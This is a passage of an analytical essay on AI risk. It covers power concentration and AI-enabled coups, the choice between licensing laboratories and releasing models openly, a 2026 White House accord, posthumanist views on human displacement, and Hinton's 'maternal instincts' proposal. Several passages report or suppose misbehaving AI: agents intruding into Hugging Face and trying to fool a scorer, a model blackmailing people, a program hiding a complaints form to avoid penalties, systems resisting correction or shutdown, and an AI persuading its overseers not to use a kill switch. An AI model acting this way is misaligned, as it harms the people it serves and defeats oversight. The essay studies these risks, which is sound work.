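The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a second catastrophic danger would remain even if alignment were solved. An aligned system, in his sense, tries to do what its operator wants. If it were also far more intelligent than any human, it would give its operator great power, and someone with a near-monopoly on such systems might become more powerful than any present government. Friederich thinks somebody would probably abuse this power eventually, because a benevolent operator may change or be replaced. The result could be a war, a permanent dictatorship, or a dictator who hands so much authority to his AI that he can't take it back.

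Friederich uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between transition risks and state risks. Misalignment is mainly a transition risk, which is highest when the technology arrives and falls close to zero once engineers know how to make AI do what they want. Obedient AI creates a state risk, which lasts as long as the systems exist. If the arrival of AGI carried a one-off 10 per cent chance of a misalignment catastrophe, and obedient AI then carried a 1 per cent chance each year of a permanent seizure of power, the accumulated chance of a seizure would exceed 10 per cent after 11 years and reach 63 per cent after a century.

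These invented figures depend on the yearly risk staying the same. If better institutions halved it every ten years, the total risk would never rise much above 18 per cent. Friederich's claim that luck is almost sure to run out is therefore too confident. But he has good reason to say that alignment alone would not reduce the yearly risk, because an aligned system does not resist an operator who ignores the rules.

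*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence, presents an extreme version of this argument. In its scenario, the head of a Pentagon programme develops the first superintelligence and decides to seize power. The post claims that nobody could stop him, so even if a democracy won the race, the result would probably be a worldwide dictatorship. This follows only if the first project can defeat everyone else before a second one catches up, which the scenario assumes.

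Friederich's remedy is to build AI that isn't aligned with any particular operator. He compares it to institutions such as universities and constitutional courts, which serve the public partly by resisting powerful individuals. Such a system would respect human rights and prevent anyone from taking it over. But a system that can resist a would-be dictator can also resist an engineer who tries to correct its values, so people would have to get those values right before giving it that ability. Friederich has since written that the development of AGI may need to slow down radically for this to turn out well.

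The safeguard that Davidson and colleagues propose is less risky. Their systems would follow ordinary instructions but refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power, and a system that only refuses can still be switched off. But a president might get past the refusal by first persuading a compliant legislature to make the seizure legal. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which orders the systems should refuse even if the law allows them.

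Coups and misalignment also make each other more likely. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a person who attempted an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the operation, and could hardly use other people to control it at the same time. In this case, an analysis of power bears most directly on catastrophic misalignment because it can identify who might have a motive to remove human checks from a system that nobody is sure they can control.

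### Restricting AI or dispersing it

People who mainly fear misalignment often want governments to license a few laboratories and inspect them closely. This would leave fewer places where something could go wrong, but would also make those laboratories more powerful. Releasing models openly would let more people use and examine them, but any of the additional developers might lose control of one. A calculation with invented figures shows how the risks of misalignment and concentrated power can move in opposite directions.

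Suppose that any laboratory able to build dangerous AI has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control of it. Suppose also that the head of each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to join a coup, and that a coup succeeds only if they all join, because any laboratory that refused could use its own AI to defend the government. If all these chances are independent, the results are as follows:

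| Number of laboratories | Chance that at least one loses control in a year | Chance that all their heads would join a coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | Almost zero |

Going from one laboratory to three makes a coup a hundred times less likely but adds two percentage points to the risk of losing control. Going from three to fifty barely reduces the risk of a coup any further but makes a loss of control very likely. On these figures, a government should license a handful of laboratories and keep them separate.

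The result for three laboratories depends on their being independent, and AI Now's work gives reason to doubt that they would be. Google competes with Anthropic and also invests in it. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the company restructured in October 2025, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone. If one supplier, or one president, could force all three laboratories to cooperate, the chance of a coup would rise from 0.1 per cent back towards 10 per cent. But a supplier's power over a laboratory is limited. A cloud company can shut down a laboratory's work by refusing to serve it, but it can't rewrite the laboratory's model that way. To know whether its laboratories are independent, a government would have to find out what each investor and supplier can make them do, and critics of the industry are good at that kind of work.

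The first column of percentages also depends on a doubtful assumption. Competition might lead each of the three laboratories to take risks that a single one would avoid, and good inspectors might reduce the risk at all of them. But inspectors can come to serve the companies they inspect. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes corporate influence over AI regulation as pervasive. A licence can protect the companies that hold one from new competitors, which would give them a strong reason to help write the rules. The regulator also shouldn't answer only to the president, since a president might be planning the coup.

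Open release works against exclusive access. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with suitable computers can run the model, and independent researchers can look for hidden loyalties. But the company can't take the weights back if the model turns out to be dangerous, and users can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Open release may also disperse less power than its supporters hope. In a social media thread, Whittaker wrote that the current "solutions" to corporate control of AI would extend it. Her example was academic research. No university can pay full price for the largest computers, so academics get cheaper access by attaching themselves to the companies. People who download a powerful model have the same problem, because a company with a million chips can run it on a scale that a university or trade union can't, and for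 many purposes power depends on that scale.

Davidson and colleagues want laboratories to share access to their best systems with several parties, without necessarily giving them all the weights. For example, a legislature could use the same AI as the president to check his plans, while the laboratory kept the weights secure. This avoids much of the conflict between sharing access and protecting the weights, but somebody has to choose the parties. If they were all government agencies and large companies, sharing would protect the powerful from one another and leave everyone else as dependent as before. Feminist scholars would ask to include unions and the people on whom officials use the systems. Those groups would need money for technical advice, because otherwise they would be consulted on documents they couldn't check.

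Public ownership does not solve the problem either. It would change who could order that a model be given a hidden loyalty but, as in the earlier comparison of two laboratories, not what a model learns from a given reward. A ministry that owned the only laboratory would recreate the situation in the first row of the table.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee these measures. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

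Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by then. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government has not appointed a common auditor, and there is no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

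The accord addresses misalignment. In the December statement, the White House said the controls would monitor models' alignment and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". If OpenAI had kept such a promise in July, its agents would probably not have got into Hugging Face. The published commitments are much weaker against a coup. The monitoring covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into systems without permission, but none of the four layers is aimed at a company leader or president who gives a model improper instructions. A hidden loyalty would not be "unexpected" to the person who ordered it. The parties to the accord are also the kinds of people Davidson and colleagues identify as possible plotters. That is a good reason to want a court or legislature involved, though it is not evidence that any of them is planning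 a coup.

The board committees could provide a check inside each company, but how much they can do depends on who controls the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can choose the directors from whom the committee is drawn. At a company with no controlling shareholder, a similar committee would be freer to oppose the chief executive.

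A personal signature is also a weak guarantee. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia and resigned as its chief executive six weeks later, on 11 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Sets Up Board Committee To Oversee National Security, Chip Export Controls*. The promise may still acquire some legal force. The law firm Arnold & Porter advises in *What's In A Name* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. Someone suing over a future intrusion could ask why a company had no outside auditor when six of its competitors had promised to hire one.

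The auditors could also do more than the accord requires. They will need access to the model and its training records to find out whether it might enter systems without permission. With the same access, they could look for hidden loyalties and check whether any one person can change the training without a colleague's approval. Congress could require both kinds of search and have the auditors report to someone other than the company that pays them.

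## Decentring the human while opposing human disempowerment: Hayles and Braidotti

Auditors who search a model for hidden loyalties and engineers who try to keep agents inside a test environment assume that people should stay in charge. Critical posthumanists have for decades attacked a related assumption, that humans rank above other beings and may use them as they like. If humans hold no privileged place, it is unclear why anyone should prevent AI from displacing them. The media theorist Joanna Zylinska asked the broader question in an essay on bioethics: "How can the human speak in the shadow of the post-humanist critique?" This difficulty mainly affects the test of value, because someone who can't say why losing human control would be bad has little reason to look for a remedy.

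### Hayles on cognition and symbiosis

*Bacteria to AI* (Hayles, 2025) argues that belief in human superiority has helped cause the planet's environmental crises. People who think their minds place them above other species also tend to feel entitled to whatever those species need.

Her alternative begins by separating cognition from consciousness. She defines cognition as interpreting information in a context that gives it meaning, and she finds it in all living things. Larsen (2026) explains in a review of *Bacteria to AI* that bacteria copy pieces of a virus's genetic material and use them to recognise the virus if it returns. Trees draw the nutrients out of their leaves when the temperature drops. Hayles's integrated cognitive framework places human thought alongside these processes and those of some computers, including AI. Each kind of cogniser has its own *umwelt*, the biologist Jakob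 von Uexküll's word for the world as it appears to a creature with particular senses and abilities.

A language model has never touched a tree, but Hayles thinks it can create meaning from the relations between words, much as people do with a word like "democracy". She disagrees with Bender, who describes such models as machines for extruding text.

Hayles calls the growing dependence between humans and intelligent machines technosymbiosis. They act together in cognitive assemblages, which are groups of people, machines and sometimes other organisms that pass information and interpretations to one another. The complaints program belongs to one, along with the customers, the remaining staff and the managers who read the monthly count of closed cases. The group leaves customers without help, though no one in it decided to. In *When We Became Posthuman*, Hayles told Damiani (2025) that it is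 "a disastrous mistake" to think that human agency is the only kind in an assemblage. The warning is useful, since managers who expect software to do only what they decided won't look for what it learned in training. But someone still has to find out which part of the assemblage produced the stock replies.

In The Good Robot's *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), Hayles points out that biologists use "symbiosis" for parasitism, in which one species benefits at the other's expense, as well as for mutually beneficial relationships. In Love & Philosophy's *Rethinking Cognition*, she adds that it is risky to become so entangled with a symbiont that you can't live without it. She thinks developed societies already depend on computers in this way.

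### Lovelock's helpful machines

The environmental scientist James Lovelock was more hopeful. In *Novacene* (2019), he imagined intelligent machines that would write their own code, free themselves from human commands and still want people's help keeping the Earth cool. Hayles calls this prediction "wistful". Given the global warming humans have already caused, she thinks it "far more likely" that such machines would "try to exterminate humans as soon as possible".

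Decentring the human has not made her complacent about machines. Her reasoning resembles the argument from instrumental convergence, because humans heat the planet and so would be an obstacle to machines whose goal was to keep it cool. But she moves quickly from humans being an obstacle to machines exterminating them. Machines able to kill eight billion people could probably replace humanity's coal-fired power stations instead, which would remove much of the problem without a war. Her reply to Lovelock also takes the machines' goal from his scenario. It doesn't explain how training would give a system that goal or any other, so it does little to meet the test of cause.

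Hayles told Love & Philosophy that people must take AI's risks into account but should not let them "dominate the picture". This fits her reply to Lovelock only if she thinks machines free of human command are unlikely, far off or avoidable. In the same conversation, she said that humans are more likely to go extinct than to survive, judging by their own history and that of other species.

### Braidotti on the business model

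In *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (Braidotti, 2025), Rosi Braidotti writes that the "centralized and unchecked business model" of today's digital capitalism poses "serious existential threats to our collective futures". She thinks President Trump's alliance with the owners of technology companies has made the threat more urgent. Braidotti likes technology and took part in the cyberfeminism of the 1990s, whose followers hoped to turn computing against the hierarchies that produced it. She objects to transhumanists because they look to the distant future while neglecting the environment, and because they promise to enhance "the human" without asking which humans would be enhanced or who would choose them.

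For a similar reason, she distrusts appeals to "the defence of humanity". They suggest that AI threatens or improves all humans equally, as a single "we", but border guards and armies already use AI to decide which people look suspicious. Braidotti's formula is that "we" may be in this predicament together, but "we" are not one and the same. Her point also applies to safety programmes. A company could monitor its border-control software for misalignment, find that it does exactly what the government ordered, and never ask how it affects the people it stops.

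Braidotti uses "existential" to mean roughly what others call power concentration. Her essay does not discuss a system that escapes its makers' control, and some of her remedies would do little about one. She wants open access, decentralised networks, community-run projects and public regulation along the lines the European Commission has proposed. Regulators could require any developer to run tests, which would also help against misalignment. Decentralisation is less certain to help, since a small cooperative can choose a bad reward as easily as a company can, and may have less money to spend on finding the mistake.

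### Estrada against preferring humans

Neither Hayles nor Braidotti says that the law should stop favouring humans over machines. Estrada (2020) comes much closer in *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, where he defines human supremacy as the view that public policy should systematically privilege human interests over others. He took the term from animal advocates and chose it knowing that it recalls white supremacy, although he acknowledges that such comparisons can be deeply insensitive to people who have suffered racism.

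Estrada's main target is Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics who argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that robots should be servants people own. She later apologised for the word "slave". In 2017, Bryson and two colleagues proposed that when equally weighty moral rights of a human and another kind of entity conflict, the law should prefer the human's. They called this a "light thumb on the scale" and accepted that it was speciesism.

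Estrada does not claim that robots suffer, and he says he has no wish to "liberate" them. He worries about what giving humans priority would do to people. A state that does this needs some way to tell who is human, and states with systems for sorting beings into types have often used them against their own populations. He quotes the philosopher Charles Mills's claim that "most persons are non-persons", meaning that societies have refused to recognise most humans as persons. In a mild modern example, websites that ask visitors to prove they are not robots by reading distorted letters have shut out blind people.

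His best case comes from Mexico, where human rights activists used simple bots on Twitter to get round state censorship. A law requiring every bot to be labelled might have exposed such activists, and silencing their bots would have silenced them. But the interests at stake were human, so Bryson's rule would have protected the activists too. The case shows that a crude rule about bots can hurt people, but not what to do when a machine's interests conflict with a person's.

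The Hugging Face intrusion is a harder case for Estrada. He could say that the agents had to be stopped because of what they did, regardless of what kind of agents they were. But OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of them without a hearing, and few people would accept treating a human intruder that way. Anyone who thinks OpenAI was entitled to do that is already classifying agents by type. Estrada wants to keep human rights law as a useful tool, as long as nobody takes it to describe the only beings that matter.

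### From decentring to indifference

Someone who thinks that posthumanists have no grounds for opposing human displacement could argue as follows:

1. Humans are not superior to other cognitive beings.
2. A group has a claim to protection only if it is superior to others.
3. Humans therefore have no claim to protection against displacement.
4. Humans have never been in sole control, because people, other organisms and machines already share agency.
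5. If agency is already shared, humans lose nothing they were entitled to when more of it passes to machines.
6. AI may therefore displace humans without wronging them.

Hayles accepts the first and fourth statements, and Braidotti would probably accept them too. The argument fails because the second and fifth are false.

If the second premise were true, it would also defeat the posthumanists' case for protecting other species. They oppose felling forests and mistreating animals without first trying to prove that other species are superior to humans. A hen has a claim to protection simply because she can be harmed. By the same reasoning, a person who can be harmed has a claim whether or not humans are special, just as denying that men are superior to women doesn't imply that nobody needs to protect men.

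The fifth premise assumes that a description of how decisions happen justifies changing who makes them. Parliaments have long relied on officials to advise ministers and draft laws, and a minister may sign regulations that she has barely read. That does not entitle the officials to dissolve parliament. If Hayles is right that AI has already penetrated human decisions at many levels, people have more reason to ask how much further the process should go.

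Hayles also resists the idea that individuals disappear into the group. Gut bacteria may influence a person's decisions, and she told The Good Robot that the Western emphasis on individuals perhaps needs correcting. But she thinks it absurd to correct it until "the boundaries of the individual disappear altogether", since organisms plainly act as individuals and strive to go on living. She gave Damiani the example of Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. Because Anna's bacteria die with her, Hayles argues, the decision must be hers rather than theirs.

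An organism's striving to live is a good reason to think it has interests. The inference is weaker for a machine, which may avoid being switched off only because it can't finish its task afterwards. If we took every attempt to avoid shutdown as proof of an interest in survival, a badly trained system would gain a moral claim through the behaviour that made it dangerous.

### Reasons that don't rank humans first

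Posthumanists also need positive reasons to oppose displacement. Interdependence is the reason closest to Hayles's vocabulary. If humans and machines depend on each other, machines that destroyed humans would damage themselves. This is reassuring at present, because people build the chips and repair the power lines, but it would stop being true once machines could do that work. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar change in companies and governments that no longer need people. Interdependence also would not protect humans from machines that were not trying to preserve themselves. Anna Karenina and her bacteria depended on each other, but this did not save the bacteria once she no longer wanted to live.

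A better reason is that an AI indifferent to humans would probably be indifferent to other species as well. To generate more electricity, it might cover farmland and then forests with solar panels. People can object to that without ranking humans above other species. A critic could answer that people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, so many animals might be better off without humans. But a misaligned system would have no particular reason to spare farmed animals. The argument also depends on the system's goals, since a system whose only goal was to protect wildlife might help other species by eliminating humans.

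Some safety researchers share this wider concern for non-humans, which shows that people can fear losing control to AI without having contempt for it. *Which types of AI alignment research*…, a LessWrong post, compares 12 kinds of research by how good they are likely to be for non-humans. It suggests that training an AI to do whatever its users want is worse for non-humans than teaching it to respect the preferences of beings in general. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, calls the supposed battle between human and non-human minds an illusion. Joe Carlsmith, who set out the six-premise case for catastrophe, begins his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* with the possibility of "gentleness" towards non-human others.

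Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican novelist and philosopher, asked which humans "the human" includes. In a 2003 essay, she argued that Western thought presents one kind of human, whom she calls "Man", as though he were the whole species. Her 1994 open letter *No Humans Involved* takes its title from a phrase that Los Angeles officials reportedly used for cases concerning the rights of young, jobless Black men. Wynter wanted an account of the human that would include everyone. She did not conclude that humans are unimportant, and her work does not justify indifference to human displacement.

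Wynter's question also has a practical use in alignment. Suppose engineers train a system to protect humanity, using written records to teach it what people value. People whom the records hardly mention, or mention only as suspects, may get little protection even if the training works perfectly. The engineers could consult more people and check whom the system overlooks. But better records would not help if the training failed and the system killed everyone, so her question does not replace the work of making training reliable.

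### Those who welcome successors

Some people do think that machines should replace humans. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the reward-based training that many AI developers use, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for a succession from humans to AI instead of resisting it. Max Tegmark recounts in *Life 3.0* that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk "speciesist" for wanting to protect humans from digital life. Page's complaint resembles Estrada's, though Estrada was defending activists against a state and Page ran one of the world's most powerful companies.

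Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, includes similar ideas. *Unpicking Extinction*, a forum post, interprets one of its founding documents as having no bias in favour of humans. On this reading, the movement's supporters want to maximise intelligence in the cosmos, and they define intelligence so broadly that it seems to include capitalism.

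People who welcome the replacement of humans by AI share the posthumanists' refusal to put humans first, but most of them keep a hierarchy with something else at the top. If greater intelligence makes a being more valuable, machines could rank above humans. Hayles rejects that hierarchy, since her whole framework opposes the idea that superior cognition gives anyone the right to dominate. Replacement also differs from having children, since parents don't usually expect other people to die to make room for theirs. Klein and D'Ignazio's principle of consent supplies a further objection, because most of the people who would be replaced have never been asked.

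A more careful successionist could do without the ladder and argue that everyone's interests count equally, and that a vast population of happy machines would have more interests than eight billion humans. Neither Hayles nor Braidotti fully answers this argument. Hayles's distinction between cognition and consciousness helps somewhat, because a machine could interpret information brilliantly without feeling anything, and a universe full of such machines might contain no happiness. But she told Love & Philosophy that synthetic intelligences have "their own kind of awareness", so she may not want to rely on that distinction here.

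Even a successionist has reason to fear misalignment. If the complaints program were powerful enough, it might fill the planet with computers that open and close imaginary cases forever. Sutton and Page would not be happy with that outcome, even though an AI would have succeeded humanity.

Other writers have looked for reasons that might persuade the machines themselves. *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety* doubts that values imposed by people would survive as AI systems repeatedly redesigned themselves. It suggests that a community of superintelligent AIs would have its own interest in avoiding catastrophes, such as experiments that might damage the fabric of reality. That interest might well last, but on its own it would protect the AI community and not necessarily us. Chakrabarti (2025), in *Epistle to the Successor*, writes to an advanced AI and argues for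 preserving humanity and its ecosystem, trying to appeal to the AI's own interests. Such arguments only work if reasons can change what the AI does, and the July agents carried on with their attack on Hugging Face after writing that it was unethical.

### When human and machine interests conflict

Hayles, quoted by Larsen, wants people to become "guardians" who ensure the welfare of all cognitive beings, "biological as well as technical". She gives humans this duty because no other species can act on a global scale to prevent the planet's collapse. This special role rests on ability and responsibility, not on greater worth. Guardians also have to know what to do when the needs of biological and technical beings conflict.

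Imagine a heatwave in which a town of 50,000 people and a data centre running a million copies of an agent need the same electricity. Assume for the sake of argument that every copy has some interest in continuing to run. The possible rules give different answers:

| Rule | Who gets the electricity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer humans when the claims are equally weighty (Bryson) | The town | Leaves open how weighty a program's claim is |
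| Count each being equally | The data centre | An owner can win any dispute by making more copies |
| Compare what each being stands to lose | Probably the town | Nobody can yet measure what a program loses, if anything |
| Protect the welfare of all cognitive beings (Hayles) | Unclear | Does not say whose welfare comes first |

Estrada would object to the example, since he criticises Bryson for assuming that concern for machines must come at people's expense. In an early paper, she and a co-author made the same complaint about fine art, which uses resources that could go to people in need. Estrada suggests that spending on public art may instead make a society more cohesive and empathetic. He is right that such conflicts are rarer than Bryson suggests, but electricity is limited in a heatwave, and the agents at OpenAI and the staff at Hugging Face could not both have achieved their aims.

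The third rule would suit posthumanists best, because it lets them compare losses without ranking species. Under this rule, the town comes first because some residents may die, whereas engineers can pause a program and restart it later. A posthumanist could also adopt the rule provisionally, accepting the reversible loss while we remain unsure what machines feel. This would protect people and endangered species from most of the goals AI systems have today. It would offer less protection if machines had a great deal to lose, and a posthumanist would then have to admit a preference for humans or accept that the machines' interests might sometimes come first.

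Someone must also decide who applies the rule. According to Larsen, Hayles thinks that creative AI will need looser controls, so that it can refuse a command if it judges the problem uninteresting, yet she also wants regulations to protect human safety and rights. These aims are compatible when the command is to write a sonnet, but if an engineer orders an agent to stop and it refuses, either the engineer must have the final word or the agent may carry on. Under Bryson's rule, the engineer would at least know what to do if the engineer's and the agent's claims were equal.

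## Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts", because he expects that people will no longer have the final say over AI once it is intelligent enough to evade their control. His proposal is relational in that it looks for safety in a bond between the strong and the weak. But a baby is safe with its mother largely because of what the mother wants. Engineers would have to produce that motive in AI before the bond could exist, and safety researchers had already been trying to produce the right motives without success.

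### Why Hinton gave up on control

Hinton presented the idea at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton expects any smart agent to adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. This is the power-seeking argument in brief. He puts the chance that AI will wipe out humans at 10 to 20 per cent. He said that people could not dominate such a system, and that the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

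He explained his proposal at more length that December to Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He thinks a kill switch would fail because a sufficiently persuasive AI would talk the person in charge of it out of using it. He pointed out that Donald Trump got others to enter the Capitol on 6 January 2021 by talking, without entering it himself. Hinton also mocked technology executives for imagining AI as a brilliant assistant, "probably female", who does the work while they take the credit. He called the wish to keep AI subservient "a sort of classic male view of the world".

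In Hinton's alternative, the AI could rewrite its own code but would not remove its concern for people, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their distress at a crying baby. If one AI mother turned on humanity, the others would restrain her. He admitted that he had held this view for only a few months and had not read all the earlier work on it.

### Motherhood as instinct

*AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) calls the proposal sexist, though not necessarily in intent. Boran thinks it assumes that care is feminine and that women naturally sacrifice themselves. She writes that when a patriarchal society builds something dangerous, its imagined solution is "to bolt a woman onto it". She also thinks the metaphor shifts responsibility away from the few privileged people who build AI and the people they are paid to serve. Replacing the men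 who build AI with women would not change whom the builders serve.

Boran's complaint about responsibility applies more to the metaphor than to Hinton himself. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, that company owners care about short-term profits, and he has campaigned for regulation. But Boran also quotes him explaining that he prefers mothers to assistants because "you can't fire your mother". If nobody can dismiss the AI, people have more reason to decide beforehand who is responsible for what it does.

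A second feminist objection is that the instinct may not exist. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that many women do not bond with their babies at once and that the attachment often develops over time. She quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men constructed the idea of a ready-made maternal instinct over decades and presented it as science.

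This correction might help Hinton's proposal. Engineers can't give a machine a mammal's evolutionary history, but they can train it, so care that people learn is a more promising model than care they are born with. The philosopher Sara Ruddick argued in *Maternal Thinking* (1989) that mothering is work that men can also do, and that people develop its characteristic ways of thinking by doing it. But parents who learn to care already have bodies, childhoods of their own and neighbours who would be appalled if they neglected a baby. Hinton mentioned this social pressure at Ai4, but an AI system much more powerful than the people around it could ignore their disapproval.

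### Care without a body

The philosopher Paul Thagard, whose criticism Boran summarises, objects that human maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Research on other mammals supports his point that maternal care depends on neural mechanisms. Damage to certain core brain regions makes both rats and sheep lose interest in their young, according to Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love*.

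This shows how mammals come to care, but it doesn't show that nothing else could produce similar behaviour. The complaints program steers towards a high count of closed cases without any hormones. For safety, it matters less whether an AI feels tenderness than whether it would keep protecting people in situations its developers never tested. Boran's version of the worry is therefore more useful. She writes that a simulation of caring does not guarantee how a machine will behave when its incentives change.

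Even in humans, the instinct to care for one's children sometimes fails, and some parents neglect or kill them. When a mother fails, the harm is terrible but limited to her family, whereas a single superintelligence might have everyone in its care.

The animal research also raises the question of whom an AI mother would treat as her child. Mother rats are attracted to pups in general, while a ewe becomes attached to her own lamb and usually drives others away. An AI that resembled the ewe might protect its owner even when this harmed everyone else, which would be useful to someone planning a coup. An AI that resembled the rat would respond to anything that showed the right signs of being human, and those signs can be faked. Reed warblers, for example, will feed a cuckoo chick that has killed their own young by pushing the eggs out of the nest, partly because its rapid calls sound like a whole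 brood. The cuckoo is another case of a young animal controlling an adult.

### How anyone would train it

McClelland (2016) discusses a scene from *Terminator 2* in which Sarah Connor watches her son play with a machine built to kill people and reflects that it would never leave him. The film's only explanation for the machine's behavior is that people in the future had reprogrammed it. Hinton's proposal also doesn't explain how to make a machine behave this way. When someone asked him how to build a maternal AI, he said "we need a lot of research on how to do that", according to Exponential's *Beyond Doom with AI*.

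Developers would first have to specify what they want. Hinton says that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying and gets rewards for being nice to it. Suppose the developers of the complaints program copy this by penalising it for every angry message it receives. Of 100 angry customers, 60 have problems it can solve. Solving them would still leave 40 angry messages, while hiding the complaints form would leave none. The penalty would therefore train the program to hide the form, although the developers wanted it to care about customers. They could reward smiles or kind words instead, but the program could get those by flattering people. Proposing to make AI care therefore only restates the alignment problem until somebody says which behaviour to reward and why rewarding it would teach the system concern for people.

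Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Hinton with his own proposal. illuminem reports that he wants developers to hard-wire objectives such as "submission to humans" and "empathy", along with simple rules like not running people over. The rule against running people over is clear enough to test, but "empathy" is no easier to specify than maternal instinct.

Even with a good reward, developers would have to check what the system had learned. During testing, a system that cares about people may behave just like one that has learned to look caring when watched.

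Hinton's argument about preservation is stronger than it may first appear, because a system deciding whether to rewrite itself would judge the change by its current goals. One that really cared about people would therefore have reason to keep caring. But the same reasoning applies to any goal. A program that had learned to prefer silence would refuse to let engineers correct it, because correction would lead to more angry messages. The more firmly an AI holds on to its motives, the more important it is that developers get them right the first time, especially if, as Hinton wants, nobody can dismiss it.

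Hinton told the Ai4 audience only that "most of them" would keep the instinct, so his plan depends on the other AI mothers controlling any that lose it. Suppose there are ten, each with a 10 per cent chance of turning against people, and humanity is lost if more than half do. If the chances are independent, the probability of losing humanity is about one in 6,800. If the ten are copies of one model and all turn together because they share its faults, the probability is one in ten. Most copies of the same model joined in the attack on Hugging Face.

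Two of Hinton's suggestions are closer to a method. He told Zhao that developers should choose training data more carefully, since nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. Anthropic's experiments give this some support, since better-chosen training documents reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. Hinton also wants research institutes in different countries to test techniques on their own best systems and share whatever stops an AI from wanting to take over. He thinks they could share these techniques without revealing how to make AI smarter, and that even rival governments would cooperate because none wants AI in charge.

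### Fei-Fei Li's answer

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, publicly disagreed with Hinton and called for "human-centred AI" that preserves people's dignity and agency. According to Boston Global Forum's *Why AI Needs a Radical Rethink* (2025), her position is that humans must stay in control from the beginning. She had already explained her reasoning in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, arguing that tools have no independent values and that people must therefore develop and govern AI responsibly.

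Hinton and Li returned to Ai4 in August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face intrusion. In *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, Buntz (2026) reports that Hinton described AIs "doing things people did not intend them to do", while Li repeated that AI is a tool and asked for "science, not science fiction". Hinton compared regulation to a car's steering wheel and said that people like Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg must not decide what regulation looks like.

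Li is right about responsibility, but her claim about values is harder to defend after July. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted OpenAI's agents to spend days trying to fool a scorer, so it is unclear whose values that aim expressed. Li could reply that people did eventually stop those agents, but Hinton is worried about systems that nobody could stop. "Keep humans in control" needs a technical method just as much as "make it care" does. Li's version does have the advantage that people can begin with the systems they have now, for instance by monitoring tests of those systems, and can decline to build one they don't know how to control.

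### Care against the child's wishes

Even if developers solved all this and built an AI that reliably cared about people, people might have only the limited control over it that babies have over their mothers. A baby can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning, but it has no say in where the family lives. An AI mother might similarly feed and protect everyone while making all the important decisions itself, which Kulveit and colleagues would call relative disempowerment.

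In an essay on care and AI alignment, Christian (2025) recalls E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops". People in it live alone in small rooms, where a Machine supplies all their needs, and they meet only through holograms. They are comfortable but have become helpless, and they die when the Machine breaks down.

Hinton could answer that a good mother wants her child to grow up. Ruddick likewise thought a mother must foster her child's growth as well as keep it alive. But growing up normally ends the mother's authority, and Hinton expects the gap in intelligence to be permanent. He says mothers want the best even for a child who will never be as clever as they are. Many disabled adults, however, have had to fight relatives and institutions that were sure they knew what was best, so his example also shows how carers can override the wishes of the people they care for.

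The political theorist Joan Tronto offers a better standard in *Moral Boundaries* (1993). She treats the response of the person receiving care as part of the care itself, because a carer who never listens to it can't know whether she is helping. An AI that met this standard would have to let people complain, refuse its help, and have it changed or removed.

Hinton complains that "alignment" assumes people agree about values, and compares aligning AI with conflicting values to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles. His own proposal has the same problem, because a mother whose children are at war has to stop one of them, protect one of them or impose a peace that neither wants.

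### A framework for grading relationships

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, draw on Braidotti, Hayles and Haraway to propose a relational framework called RELATE. Because nobody can verify whether an AI is conscious, they ask instead what obligations arise from the relationships people form with AI systems.

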